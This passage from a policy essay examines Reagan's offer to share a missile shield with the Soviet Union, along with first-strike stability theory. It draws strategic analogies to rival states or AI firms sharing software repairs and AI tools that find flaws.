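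The numbers are an illustration, but analysts made the same point at the time. In a published debate, *Star Wars* (1986), John Pike quoted a saying that "a leaking umbrella is more effective against a drizzle than a downpour", meaning that an imperfect shield works better against a victim's weakened retaliation than against a first attack. *Is Nuclear Deterrence Rational, and Will Star Wars Help?* (Brams 1987) reached a similar result with game theory. Two sides without shields can always keep the peace by threatening to retaliate, but shields add an equilibrium in which both strike first. The danger is greater if one shield is better than the other.

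A Russian calculation from around 2000 resembles the warhead example. Small Wars Journal's *Missile Defense, The Future of Arms Control, and the Three-Body Problem* (2026) describes the analyst Alexander Pikayev's assessment of an American plan for up to 250 interceptors. Russia's arsenal was shrinking, and if a first strike destroyed 80 to 90% of its missile silos, only 20 to 30 missiles might be left to fire back. Pikayev concluded that the planned system would probably stop them.

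Some theorists think that equal shields do no harm. Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive Weapons and Star Wars*, model two countries that can attack each other repeatedly. Peace lasts as long as both care enough about the future. Equal shields don't change how much they must care, because the shields reduce both the gain from a surprise attack and the harm from the punishment that follows by the same proportion. Unequal shields make peace harder to keep, because the better protected country has less to fear from starting a war. Chassang and Padró i Miquel likewise found that a country that acquires defensive weapons alone has more reason to attack.

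The results for equal shields differ because Giacomello and Lambertini assume that a shield stops a fixed share of any attack and that an attack does not destroy the victim's weapons. If each shield in the warhead example stopped a quarter of incoming warheads, rather than up to 250, 150 of the victim's remaining 200 would get through, which would probably be enough to deter the attack. A real missile shield has a limited number of interceptors, so the warhead example seems more realistic.

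### Fewer weapons or better shields

In the example, the danger comes from mid-sized shields. A shield that stopped fewer than 200 warheads would let some retaliation through, and one that stopped 1,000 would defeat any attack. A shield between those sizes gives an advantage to the side that strikes first, as long as each warhead that gets through destroys at least one land-based warhead.

Two studies from RAND, an American research institute, fit this pattern. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defences built in competition with the other side's missiles generally make a first strike more tempting. But they thought a low level of defence might be safe, enough to stop an accidental launch or a small attack by a third country. The first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level. Kent and DeValk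 (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, found that the superpowers could move to strong defences without passing through a dangerous period if the defences could survive an attack. They were more pessimistic if the defences were vulnerable, or if both sides kept adding weapons that could destroy protected targets without making their own forces harder to destroy. In the warhead example, a state that put 900 of its 1,000 warheads at sea would be in danger only from a shield that stopped at least 900.

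The physicist Alvin Weinberg wanted to cut the weapons as well. Barkenbus (1985) reports in *Alvin Weinberg and Averting Nuclear War* that Weinberg had argued for some 25 years that defences and disarmament belong together. Weinberg called the latest version of the idea "Defense-Protected Build-down". Suppose that both states in the example scrap their 800 land-based warheads before building any shields. Each side's remaining 200 warheads are at sea, where a surprise attack can't destroy them. If each side then builds a shield that stops 100 warheads, 100 from each side still get through, so striking first gains nothing. Once the shields can stop 200, neither side can hit the other.

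States can start building defences before they have made all their cuts. In *A model of defense-protected build-down* (1989), each side begins by defending its own missiles so that more would survive an attack. The two then take turns cutting their forces, and each keeps the level of deterrence it wants at every step. One side can start alone without becoming more vulnerable. Suppose 200 of a state's warheads would survive an attack, and defences around its silos would save another 200 land-based warheads. The state could then count on 400 survivors and retire some of its force. Its opponent would then face a smaller attack and could make a cut of its own.

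The main objection is that one side might rebuild its weapons behind its shield. If both sides had 200 warheads and shields that stopped 200, a state that secretly built 800 more could destroy its opponent's cities and block all of the retaliation. An article in Small Wars Journal defending a modern version of the idea argues that openness about launches and limits on warheads per missile would make rebuilding slower and easier to see, and that a state can already break out of today's arrangements in similar ways. This is reasonable, but it makes the whole plan depend on inspection.

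Making the shields better than any possible attack would avoid the need for cuts, but it would probably be ruinously expensive. A study by Glenn Kent, described in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American defence with a larger attack, and for less than the defence cost. That conclusion would not apply to a cheap and nearly perfect defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) finds that states are best off when defence has a large advantage, because they can then deter attacks with few weapons. They do worst when the balance is at some point between a large advantage for defence and a large advantage for attack.

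### What carries over to AI

Unlike a missile shield, a software repair can remove weapons as well as protect against them. Suppose the power companies of two hostile states run the same control software, and both governments know of a flaw in it. Repairing it in both countries protects each side's grid and removes a weapon from each side's arsenal, as if both had cut their missiles and built their shields in one step. The repair also keeps working however many times attackers try to use the flaw. Defences that rely on people to respond to each intrusion are more like missile interceptors, because a large enough attack can overwhelm them.

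Timing still matters, because a leader that repairs its own systems months before telling the rival can exploit the flaw in the meantime without fear that the rival will do the same. A state that secretly vaccinated its population against an engineered virus would have a similar advantage. A leader that wants to reassure another state should therefore release the repair or vaccine to both countries at the same time.

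A tool that finds flaws is more dangerous to share, because each state could use it to repair its own software and to search the other's. Finding a flaw may take hours and repairing it weeks. In between, each side would hold a stock of attacks that would soon stop working, and might be tempted to use them while it could. But withholding the tool has a drawback too, because the rival's own model would probably miss many flaws that the leader could find, as Echo's test of three models suggests.

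The comparison with nuclear war has limits. A cyberattack on a power grid leaves the victim's missiles intact, so the attacker still has to fear retaliation. But if AI can disable nuclear forces or shoot down the missiles that survive a first strike, the first-strike problem is as serious as it is in nuclear war. A gradual build-down is also much harder to plan, because the two sides can count warheads but nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws the other side's software contains. Courts and the police make a first strike much less attractive for firms, whose greater worry is what the tool reveals about a competitor's private code.

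A nuclear state might do most for stability by protecting its rival's ability to retaliate. Repairing flaws in the rival's nuclear command system would let more of the rival's forces survive an attack, which is what Weinberg's followers wanted from defences around missile silos. But no government is likely to let its main adversary scan that system's software. The rival would want to run the scanning tool itself, and could then use it to look for flaws in the leader's command system.

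## What Reagan offered the Soviet Union

Reagan's offer to share a missile shield with the Soviet Union raised a similar difficulty, because some of his officials feared that sharing it would teach the Soviets how to get past it. The American government has since declassified much of its debate about how to keep this promise.

In *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983), a televised speech of 23 March, Reagan announced the decision that led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to find out by the early 1990s whether a defence against ballistic missiles could work. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Reykjavik summit, the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), who advise the president, thought the most promising designs had several layers. These would hit missiles while their engines were burning, warheads as they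 coasted through space, and the remaining warheads as they fell. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let each superpower defend only one site, but it allowed research, and either country could withdraw with six months' notice. The United States never deployed SDI, so Reagan was offering to share a system that had not been built.

### Early remarks and a plan for joint control

Within a week of the speech, Reagan told reporters that a future president could offer the finished defence to the Soviets, to prove that they no longer needed their missiles. In an election debate in October 1984, he again said that the United States could give it to them. He meant a working system, but gave no date and did not explain how the Soviets would receive it. Supporters of SDI also raised the possibility of sharing the technology itself and coordinating when each side deployed, according to a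 paper from the 1980s republished by the Nautilus Institute (2012).

Reagan first met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985. He told Gorbachev that the United States would share a missile defence if its research produced one, and proposed that each side open its laboratories to the other's experts. In a secret meeting in February 1986, he reminded his advisers of the "principle of sharing SDI at the deployment stage", as the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) recounts.

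Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to control the shield together. He worked on a paper about this in October 1985 with Herbert Meyer of the Central Intelligence Agency. They considered adding a paragraph on the technology of joint control, but Meyer explained that it would only distract the reader from "a political proposal", according to a source note in the State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*. On 17 December Keyworth wrote to Reagan proposing joint control of missile defences in space. In principle, neither country could then use the shield to protect itself while attacking the other.

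A group drawn from several government departments studied Keyworth's idea and advised against it. The national security adviser, John Poindexter, gave Reagan the results in July 1986, in a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*. Depending on the details, joint control might let the Soviets secretly interfere with the system so that it failed when the United States needed it. Or it might give them information that they could use to design countermeasures. Poindexter's staff planned to look at other ways of sharing, including other forms of joint control, and the group had drawn up ten criteria for judging them. An acceptable scheme would:

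- fit American strategy, be stable in a crisis and allow verification
- leave America's allies no less secure and its alliances no weaker
- protect American intelligence sources and methods
- leave the United States able to build an effective defence
- show credibly that the United States was not seeking superiority
- follow American policy on transferring technology
- give both sides access to technical advances "where appropriate"
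- be technically feasible
- be invulnerable to circumvention or countermeasures
- not raise the cost of the defence above its benefits to the United States.

Each of these is sensible, but they are hard to satisfy together. Soviet experts could hardly have been sure that the United States wasn't seeking superiority without examining the system closely, which would have shown them how to defeat it. None of the ten required the scheme to protect the Soviet Union.

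### Sharing after tests that both sides had watched

By then Reagan had a different plan. At a meeting on 6 June 1986, over three years after the speech, Poindexter told the president's senior advisers that they still needed to "figure out a way" to share the benefits of the defence, according to the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council*. He also warned that SDI would not be ready before Reagan left office, so they had about two years to make sure the programme outlived the administration.

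Defense secretary Caspar Weinberger's notes from that day survive as the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1986). Reagan wanted to invite the Soviets to watch tests of the shield. He would tell them that its deployment depended on the complete and verified elimination of nuclear weapons, and once it worked, he would make it available to them and the rest of the world. The shield would then protect everyone if another country later built missiles.

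On 12 June, Reagan told his advisers that the United States did not want to be able to strike first, but that the Soviets would probably not believe this, according to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (1986). He again proposed witnessed tests, no deployment until both sides had eliminated their ballistic missiles, and sharing the system with the world. James Baker, the treasury secretary, asked whether the United States would agree to share before the missiles were gone. Weinberger agreed that the timing was a problem, and Reagan replied that the two sides would have to negotiate how to coordinate deployment with the elimination of missiles.

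Poindexter then circulated a written summary of Reagan's position, the most precise early version of the offer. Both sides would continue their research, and each would invite the other to observe its tests. Neither would deploy a shield until they had agreed to reduce their ballistic missiles, and they would then deploy in phases matched to the reductions. Once these tests showed that a system worked, the side that built it would share it with the other. Later, "all responsible nations" would get it too.

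This was more favourable to the Soviets than what Reagan had said at the meeting. They could have received the shield after successful tests, while they still had some missiles, and neither side would have had to make all its cuts at once. Phasing the cuts also resembles Schelling's method of dividing a large exchange into small ones. Observation would have helped the Soviets judge whether the shield worked, but not who would control it in a war.

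The offer changed again the next day. Reagan told Secretary of State George Shultz that each side could continue its research and then "share the knowledge" when it decided to deploy, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the June meetings. Sharing knowledge might mean much less than sharing a finished system, because the Soviets could have received excellent blueprints and still needed ten years to build the factories and rockets.

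The Pentagon worried more about losing SDI in the negotiations than about the details of sharing it. Before the 12 June meeting, Fred Ikle, its head of policy, advised Weinberger to delay so that nobody would rush forward a bad proposal, such as a tighter commitment to the ABM Treaty. In his *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)* (1986), he argued that the Soviets did not need much reassurance, because they knew that the United States could not deploy a shield for many years and that using weapons in orbit to damage targets on the ground would be foolishly expensive. If he was right, there was little reason to give them the shield to reassure them. Reagan disagreed. According to the summary of his position, he believed the Soviets genuinely feared an American first strike.

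### The letter of 25 July 1986

Reagan put the offer in writing in a private letter to Gorbachev on 25 July. He had first wanted to make a concrete proposal to share the benefits of the defence if the research succeeded. Weinberger objected that it made little sense to share a defence with a country that kept large numbers of missiles to defeat it. Reagan's advisers agreed, so the letter also called for a plan to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles. Reagan explained this a few months later in *National Security Decision Directive 250*, which the State Department has published.

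Reagan at first declined to give details of the proposals in public, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Reagan Letter to Soviets Was ‘Responsive’*, but he described the main terms at the United Nations in September. Both sides would stay within the ABM Treaty's limits through 1991. After that, a country that wanted to deploy a shield would have to propose a plan for sharing its benefits and for eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks brought no agreement, the country could give six months' notice and deploy anyway, so the terms would have required the United States to propose sharing but not to share.

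In September, almost two months after Reagan sent Gorbachev the letter, American officials still disagreed about what it offered. Weinberger maintained that it called for one treaty, negotiated immediately, covering every part of the proposal. The NSC staff read it as an agreement containing a treaty that the two sides would negotiate now but bring into effect later, under certain conditions. Robert Linhard, who worked on arms control for the NSC, described the dispute in *Memorandum From Robert Linhard of the National Security Council Staff* (1986).

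The letter included a promise not to deploy a shield for about seven and a half years. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, thought this was long enough to reduce SDI to a bargaining chip and discourage its supporters in Congress. Peter Rodman of the NSC staff replied that the United States had given up nothing, because deployment was expected to take about that long anyway and might take longer. He reported the argument to Poindexter in *Electronic Message From Peter Rodman of the National Security Council Staff*.

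Rodman was probably right. A memorandum of 14 July in the files of Jack Matlock, the NSC's Soviet specialist (Reagan Library, *Matlock Chron July 1986 (3)*), estimated how soon each part of SDI could be ready. Its author thought that no deployment was credible in less than 13 to 15 years, apart from an old design that used nuclear-armed interceptors. Promising to wait seven and a half years for something that would take at least 13 is not much of a costly signal. Weinberger himself later told Reagan that the pledge had involved no real cost to the programme.

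### What was on the table at Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Reagan described his offer on television the next day, in his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. The two countries would immediately sign a treaty letting Soviet observers attend American tests of the shield. If the shield proved practical, both sides would eliminate their offensive missiles, and then the United States would share "the benefits of advanced defenses". He compared keeping a shield after the missiles were gone to keeping gas masks after countries outlawed poison gas.

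In the final session, Reagan told Gorbachev that the United States would make the defence available to the Soviets if they wanted it, but Gorbachev didn't believe him. The offer is recorded in the American notes, in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986).

Reagan promised in conversation to share the shield, but the written proposals his negotiators asked the Soviets to sign did not mention sharing. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986), which Shultz sent to the negotiators in Geneva ten days later, contains the exact texts. Under the last proposal, both countries would have stayed in the ABM Treaty for ten years, cut their strategic weapons by half in the first five, and eliminated all their offensive ballistic missiles in the next five. After that, "either side could deploy defenses if it so chose unless the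 parties agree otherwise." The Soviets would have gained the right to build their own shield, but no claim on the American one. Shultz told the negotiators that the July letter was still on the table, so the United States had not withdrawn the offer to share.

Eliminating the missiles first would have made the shield less dangerous to share, since neither side would have had ballistic missiles for a first strike, but also less valuable to receive. Reagan expected that it would then serve as insurance against hidden missiles and as a defence against other countries. He also insisted that the United States be free to move to a defence after 1996 "unilaterally if need be".

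### An international shield

By the end of the year, Weinberger wanted to move faster. Alton Keel, the acting national security adviser, told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President’s Acting Assistant for National Security Affairs (Keel)* that Weinberger planned to recommend a first deployment in 1993, with weapons in orbit that would ram Soviet missiles soon after launch. That date was at least six years earlier than the July memorandum had described as credible. The Pentagon roughly estimated the cost through 2001 at $32 to $60 billion, according to another State Department document.

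In February 1987, Reagan proposed a new form of sharing, "an international SDI" that would defend against any ballistic missile, whoever launched it. The countries involved would agree in advance that the system would be designed this way, and an international group would monitor the work. Weinberger asked whether the United States would go ahead even if the Soviets refused. "Hell no! We would press forward," Reagan replied, evidently meaning that he would not wait for them. This account comes from the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, which is a close paraphrase rather than a transcript.

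His advisers were polite but unenthusiastic. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to keep the United Nations out of it. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser, expected the Soviets to fill the international group with people they could influence. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that it would take a whole new order of negotiation. Shultz reminded everyone that the United States was offering to share the benefits of SDI, "not the technology". He saw getting rid of all ballistic missiles as a clear way for the whole world to share those benefits. On that reading, the United States could keep its promise without handing over any equipment.

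In a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)* to Reagan, Frank Carlucci, Poindexter's successor, described how an international shield might work. An international body would control sensors and interceptors in orbit and set them to fire at every ballistic missile but ignore peaceful space launches. It could launch test missiles to check that nobody had rigged the system. Each country would keep control of its own defences on the ground. Reagan also hoped that other countries would contribute to the system, and that he could turn the idea into a treaty he would be willing to sign immediately.

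Carlucci thought such an offer might calm Soviet fears and give the Soviets less reason to attack the shield in a crisis. But they would accept it only if they could verify for themselves that the system wasn't rigged. They would probably need access to its software and command systems, and could use what they learned to design countermeasures. Even the tests would give them useful data. The interceptors would also rely on American early-warning satellites, so the Soviets could learn how well the United States detected launches. The same problem had counted against Keyworth's plan seven months earlier.

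Two studies were under way by then. Officials had started the first, called Thresher Rain, in the summer of 1986, at Reagan's request, to support the offer in the July letter. It had produced broad options and criteria, and was now assessing the technical costs, benefits and risks of each option. The second, a quick study by Adelman's agency, would compare Reagan's idea with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviets had resisted. It would also examine how the shared shield would affect American security if the Soviets joined without changing their political system or their aims. Reagan approved Carlucci's request to coordinate the two studies. Reagan left office in January 1989 without an agreement to share anything.

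### How the offer answers the five questions

Nobody could tell the Soviets whether the shield would work. According to the July 1986 memorandum, the lasers and particle beams meant for rising missiles needed to improve roughly a millionfold or more. The laser stations in early designs would not have survived even a very simple attack, and moving them to a safer height would have required lasers another hundred times brighter. Designs with weapons in space typically needed 50 to 100 million pounds of equipment in orbit, which would have cost $150 to $300 billion to launch at the space shuttle's prices. Reagan reasonably answered part of this by saying that a much smaller shield would be enough once both sides had scrapped their missiles.

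In most versions, the Soviets would have received their share last. This order is partly defensible, because the Americans would have scrapped their missiles too, and Weinberg's build-down also put cuts before shields. But the Soviets, unlike the Americans, would have given up their greatest strength before they received any protection. Shultz had told Reagan in June that building large numbers of land-based missiles was the one thing the Soviet military was really good at, and the last written proposal at Reykjavik would have let both countries keep bombers and cruise missiles.

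Whether the Soviet Union would have stayed protected depends on which version Reagan carried out. The United States could not have switched off a complete system that the Soviets owned and ran themselves. It could have weakened an international shield guided by American satellites much more easily, presumably by withholding satellite data, and would still have had its own defences on the ground.

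Weinberger was willing to promise that the United States would never put weapons in space designed to kill people on earth. That promise would have addressed one way of using the shield for attack, but not the danger to first-strike stability. Reagan proposed to address that danger by eliminating the missiles.

Later presidents and Congress could have blocked delivery, a clear case of the type shift problem. The July memorandum put the earliest credible date for a new kind of shield at 1999, three presidential elections away. A treaty would have bound those presidents better than a letter, but if it had a withdrawal clause like the ABM Treaty's, they could have left with six months' notice. Reagan's officials thought hard about how to bind his successors, but mostly to building the shield rather than sharing it. In June 1986, for example, Shultz described the main aim of a treaty as "how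 to lock in SDI" for later administrations.

### Whether Reagan meant it

The best evidence that Reagan was sincere is that he kept returning to the idea in secret meetings, where he had no Soviet audience to impress. He asked for the studies himself. He also went further than his advisers wanted, first with a shared system and then with an international one. The National Security Archive concludes that several people at the 12 June meeting undoubtedly disagreed with sharing, but that Reagan insisted.

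Some of his motives were less generous. The Archive notes that he wrongly believed Soviet research on missile defence was at least level with American research, and probably ahead. If so, he would have thought he was giving away less than he was. He also saw an advantage at home, telling his advisers in February 1987 that if the United States had already agreed to share the shield internationally, he would "love to see Congress try to cut the funds for SDI". This doesn't show that he was insincere, and having something to gain from a formal promise may even have made it a little more believable.

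His officials were much more doubtful that the United States could do what he wanted. Following up on the June 1986 meetings, three senior NSC staff members tried to design an initiative that would answer Soviet fears of a first strike. According to the Archive, the most they could suggest was letting observers attend and verify the tests. Weinberger said in February 1987 that the idea of sharing had "always scared the pants off some". Carlucci's memorandum from that month still included no way to prove to the Soviets that the shield was what the United States said it was without also helping them defeat it.

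The Archive suggests that Reykjavik might have gone differently if Gorbachev had seen the minutes of the 12 June meeting. The minutes show that Reagan privately wanted to share the shield. They also show that his treasury secretary had to ask whether sharing would come before or after the missiles were gone, and that Reagan left the timing to be negotiated.

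## Why the Soviet Union did not accept the offer

Gorbachev had not seen those minutes. He had only Reagan's word, and he told Reagan at two summits that he did not believe it. Disbelief is one explanation for the Soviet refusal. Another is that Gorbachev would have refused even a promise he believed, because he did not want both countries to have such shields. A state that makes a similar offer today would need to know which problem it has, because stronger guarantees can help only if the rival wants the protection but doubts the promise.

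### "Even milk factories"

At Geneva in November 1985, Gorbachev asked Reagan, with some emotion, why he would not believe that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan answered that nobody could tell Americans to rely on his personal faith rather than on a sound defence. Gorbachev then questioned whether Reagan's promise to share was sincere, since the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. This exchange, recorded in the American notes that the State Department has published, was awkward for Reagan because he wanted Gorbachev to trust his promise about the shield just after declining to trust Gorbachev's about Soviet missiles.

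Gorbachev had already raised trust in a letter that March. He wrote that trust would not grow if a leader talked "as if in two languages", one for private contacts and one for the audience (Hunt and Reynolds, *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*).

Gorbachev gave his bluntest answer at Reykjavik on the afternoon of 11 October 1986. He said that the Soviet Union would not build a defence like SDI and had another solution. Reagan suggested that both countries go ahead, and that the Soviets could give their system to the Americans if it turned out better. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea of sharing seriously. The United States would not give the Soviets oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", he said, and giving them its high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said that he would give up the project if he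 thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained. This account comes from the American notes, held by the National Security Archive.

*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) compares the American notes of the summit with the Soviet transcripts, which were published in Moscow in 1993. It finds differences in wording and detail but no direct contradictions. In the American notes of the last session, Reagan promised to make the defence available to the Soviets, while in the Soviet version, which the US government's FBIS translated as *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1993), he said that the United States was ready to turn over "the results of the research". Gorbachev did not ask Reagan which he meant, and went back to his own proposal.

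Gorbachev's argument about the milk factories was a good one. He could not observe what the United States would do with a finished shield, so he looked at how it treated the Soviet Union when much less was at stake. One AI firm could judge another in the same way. A competitor wondering whether Anthropic would protect it could note that Anthropic had cut off Windsurf's access to an ordinary coding tool.

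Reagan gave a reasonable reply the next morning. According to the National Security Archive's copy of the American notes, he said that the United States would share "out of our own self-interest", because the technology would threaten no one if everyone had it. Selling the Soviets dairy equipment brought no such benefit. But few of Reagan's officials accepted this reasoning, so Gorbachev had good reason to doubt the American government, even if his doubts were unfair to Reagan.

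Gorbachev may have accepted that Reagan was sincere and still expected the United States to keep its technology. Shultz recalled in his memoir that after one of Reagan's speeches at Geneva, Gorbachev said, "I can see that you really mean what you say." The official notes do not include the remark, and Shultz was writing years later.

### Objections to the shield itself

A rival might also worry that a later president would drop the promise. Theory suggests that this was a serious danger, but the records of the two summits show little sign that Gorbachev raised it. The closest remark came from Reagan, who told Gorbachev that the leaders in power ten years later might find the shield too expensive and give it up (*Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, 1986). Reagan meant this as reassurance. Gorbachev could just as well have concluded that those leaders might keep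 the shield but not share it, but he replied only that tests should stay in the laboratory.

His adviser Georgy Arbatov addressed the problem of trust more directly. During the overnight talks between the two sides' experts, he told Paul Nitze that the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust", and that the Soviets therefore could not accept them. He was talking about the whole plan, in which the United States would go on testing defences while both sides scrapped their missiles, and not just the offer to share defences.

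Gorbachev argued that the United States could use the system for attack. He said at Geneva that weapons built to stop missiles in space could also strike the earth, and that the Soviet Union could never be sure they would not be used that way. Reagan's offer of open laboratories did not satisfy him, because he was willing to verify a ban on such weapons but not the process of developing them. At Reykjavik, Reagan replied to the fear of attack from space by saying that ballistic missiles were the quickest and surest way to hit targets on earth. This was a strong reply as long as both sides had missiles, but it would have been weaker after they had scrapped them, as Reagan was proposing.

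The fear of a first strike has better support in Soviet sources. After Reagan's 1983 speech, Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate, according to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet adviser on the defence industry. Podvig points out that American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences in 1983, judging that the Soviets would value them mainly against an American retaliation already weakened by a Soviet first strike.

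Soviet leaders also discussed the danger in private. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, met two days after Reykjavik, and its working notes survive as *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986). Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, said that whoever dominates in space can strike first, though he may have been repeating a Chinese argument. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, said that SDI was not a shield and that its purpose was "completely different". Yegor Ligachev said the Americans dreamed of using it to disarm the Soviet Union. Although the members spent much of the meeting planning propaganda against SDI and may have been rehearsing some of these arguments, they were speaking to each other rather than to Americans.

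Gorbachev had told Reagan on 11 October that SDI was not a military concern for the Soviet Union at present. It is hard to know which of these statements to believe. Podvig notes a similar contradiction in later statements by Soviet officials, who usually insist that they saw the limits of SDI very early, yet admit that it seriously worried their leaders.

### The price of accepting

Reagan's offer included the freedom to test a shield and later deploy it. Gorbachev wanted both countries to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to keep research on space defences in the laboratory while they eliminated their strategic weapons. Reagan accepted the ten years but not the laboratory limit.

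In the final session, Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a "fool and irresponsible leader" if he let the Americans test in space while the Soviets destroyed their missiles. He added that they could sign in two minutes if Reagan would ban tests in space. He was therefore willing to sign an agreement that would have given the Soviet Union no share of any shield.

Gorbachev did not invent the demand at Reykjavik as an excuse. According to the National Security Archive, his January 1986 plan for abolishing nuclear weapons already included a ban on space weapons and strict observance of the ABM Treaty. But the details could change, and by 30 October the Politburo was discussing a new position that would allow tests in the air and on the ground, though not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's terms for research. That seems too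 strong, because the new position still excluded tests in space.

This condition also helps to answer Savranskaya and Blanton's question of what would have happened if Gorbachev had simply "pocketed" the offer. They suggest that the United States would then have been under pressure to deliver, against fierce opposition from its own military and foreign policy officials. If Gorbachev had merely disbelieved the promise, he could have accepted it with little to lose and let Reagan fail to keep it. But he would first have had to let the Americans test in space, and he expected to get nothing in return.

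### Whether a believed promise would have been enough

Several pieces of evidence suggest that Gorbachev did not want the shield anyway. In his September 1986 reply to Reagan's July letter, which is included in Savranskaya and Blanton's collection, he rejected Reagan's plan for the ABM Treaty as a route to military superiority and did not mention sharing.

On the morning of 12 October, Reagan reminded Gorbachev that the United States had proposed a binding treaty on sharing. Later in that session, Shultz read out questions for the negotiators, including how the two countries could move together towards relying on defences. Gorbachev interrupted to say that the Soviets "did not recognize the concept". It was the United States that intended to deploy SDI, he said, and the Soviet Union would not help make that possible. That afternoon he asked, "And why force us to sign SDI? Perhaps we might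 have other interests." He wanted the two sides to go ten years without testing in space and then be free to find "something different".

Two days later, the Politburo discussed the summit at length. Its members had all received the records of the conversations, but according to the working notes, none mentioned the offer to share.

Gorbachev didn't ask for better terms, such as a delivery date or a say in who would control the system. This is only weak evidence that disbelief wasn't the main obstacle, because someone who thinks an offer is worthless has no reason to bargain over it. His refusal to recognise a joint move to defences is harder to explain by disbelief alone.

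However, Soviet officials were interested in missile defence. On 15 July 1985, the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes, which Podvig describes. One covered ground-based defences, including interceptors to protect Moscow and short-range systems to protect missile silos. The other covered space weapons and ways to attack satellites, and included studies of weapons that could strike the earth from orbit. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a multilayered defence, but the leadership did not commit to deploying any of it.

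Podvig finds that the defence industry was behind these programmes and used SDI to get money for projects it already had. Officials who worried that defences would make war more likely had almost no influence on the industry's decisions, and they had no alternative to offer until arms control gave them one. In 1986, engineers were preparing a spacecraft called Skif-DM, a step towards a laser that could attack satellites. After Reykjavik, it became embarrassing to test such equipment while asking the Americans not to, and in February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The spacecraft flew in May with most of its experiments removed, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit.

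Some people in Moscow might have been glad to receive American technology, if only to study it, but Gorbachev was not one of them in October 1986. He would probably have refused Reagan's terms even if he had believed the promise, because they still required him to allow tests in space. But his objection to the tests was partly connected to his doubt about the promise. He feared, in part, a shield that only the Americans had, and he would have feared it less if he had been sure of receiving the same one. Some danger would have remained until both sides had scrapped their missiles, since even equal shields can reward the side that strikes first.

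### Cheaper ways to defeat a shield

Gorbachev also needed American help less than Reagan supposed, because his experts thought they could defeat the shield. Shortly after the 1983 speech, a Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely to be deployed before about 2000. In December 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*, Velikhov and others publicly described possible countermeasures, including mines in orbit, coatings to deflect lasers, and more missiles.

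On 14 October 1986, the same day that it discussed Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up this work. They presented two programmes in July 1987, and the leadership approved them soon afterwards. Podvig lists many of the measures:

- engines that finish burning sooner, so that a rising missile is exposed for less time
- missiles that spin, so that a laser cannot keep heating the same spot
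- decoys and warheads that can manoeuvre
- weapons to attack the shield's satellites.

Engineers also studied what they called a modular missile. A single hit on a rising missile destroys all its warheads, so the engineers planned to give the large R-36M2 eight separate second stages, which would split it into many targets much earlier in its flight. They estimated that this would greatly improve its chances of getting through defenses, with little loss in the weight it could carry.

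Most of the projects used proven technology and were relatively cheap. The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) also found that when Reagan announced SDI, the Soviets were already working on many weapons and technologies that could contribute to a response. They never put most of the new measures into service. By 1990 only three anti-SDI projects, a missile system and two anti-satellite weapons, had reached flight tests. But Podvig argues that the plans gave Soviet leaders enough confidence to go ahead with arms reductions, and that in 1987 they effectively stopped treating SDI as an obstacle. That year they signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, although the United States had neither given up SDI nor shared it.

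This is good evidence that the Soviets did not need a shared shield to feel secure enough to negotiate. Gorbachev had told the Politburo that the important thing was to ensure the "inevitability of our retaliatory strike". Countermeasures could do that without American help, and no later president could take them away. An American shield would also have been of little use to the Soviets if their experts were right, because American missiles could presumably have used the same countermeasures to get past it. A state that doubts another's offer of AI protection might similarly prefer to spend its money preserving its ability to retaliate.

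### A negotiation about much more than sharing

The Americans had not built the shield, so they could not deliver it or let the Soviets inspect it. The Soviet refusal is therefore weak evidence of how a rival would respond to protection that already works, such as a repair for its banking software that it could test the same day. The refusal also concerns only promises between states. A firm that received a similar offer from a competitor would not have to destroy its best weapons first, as the Soviets would have.

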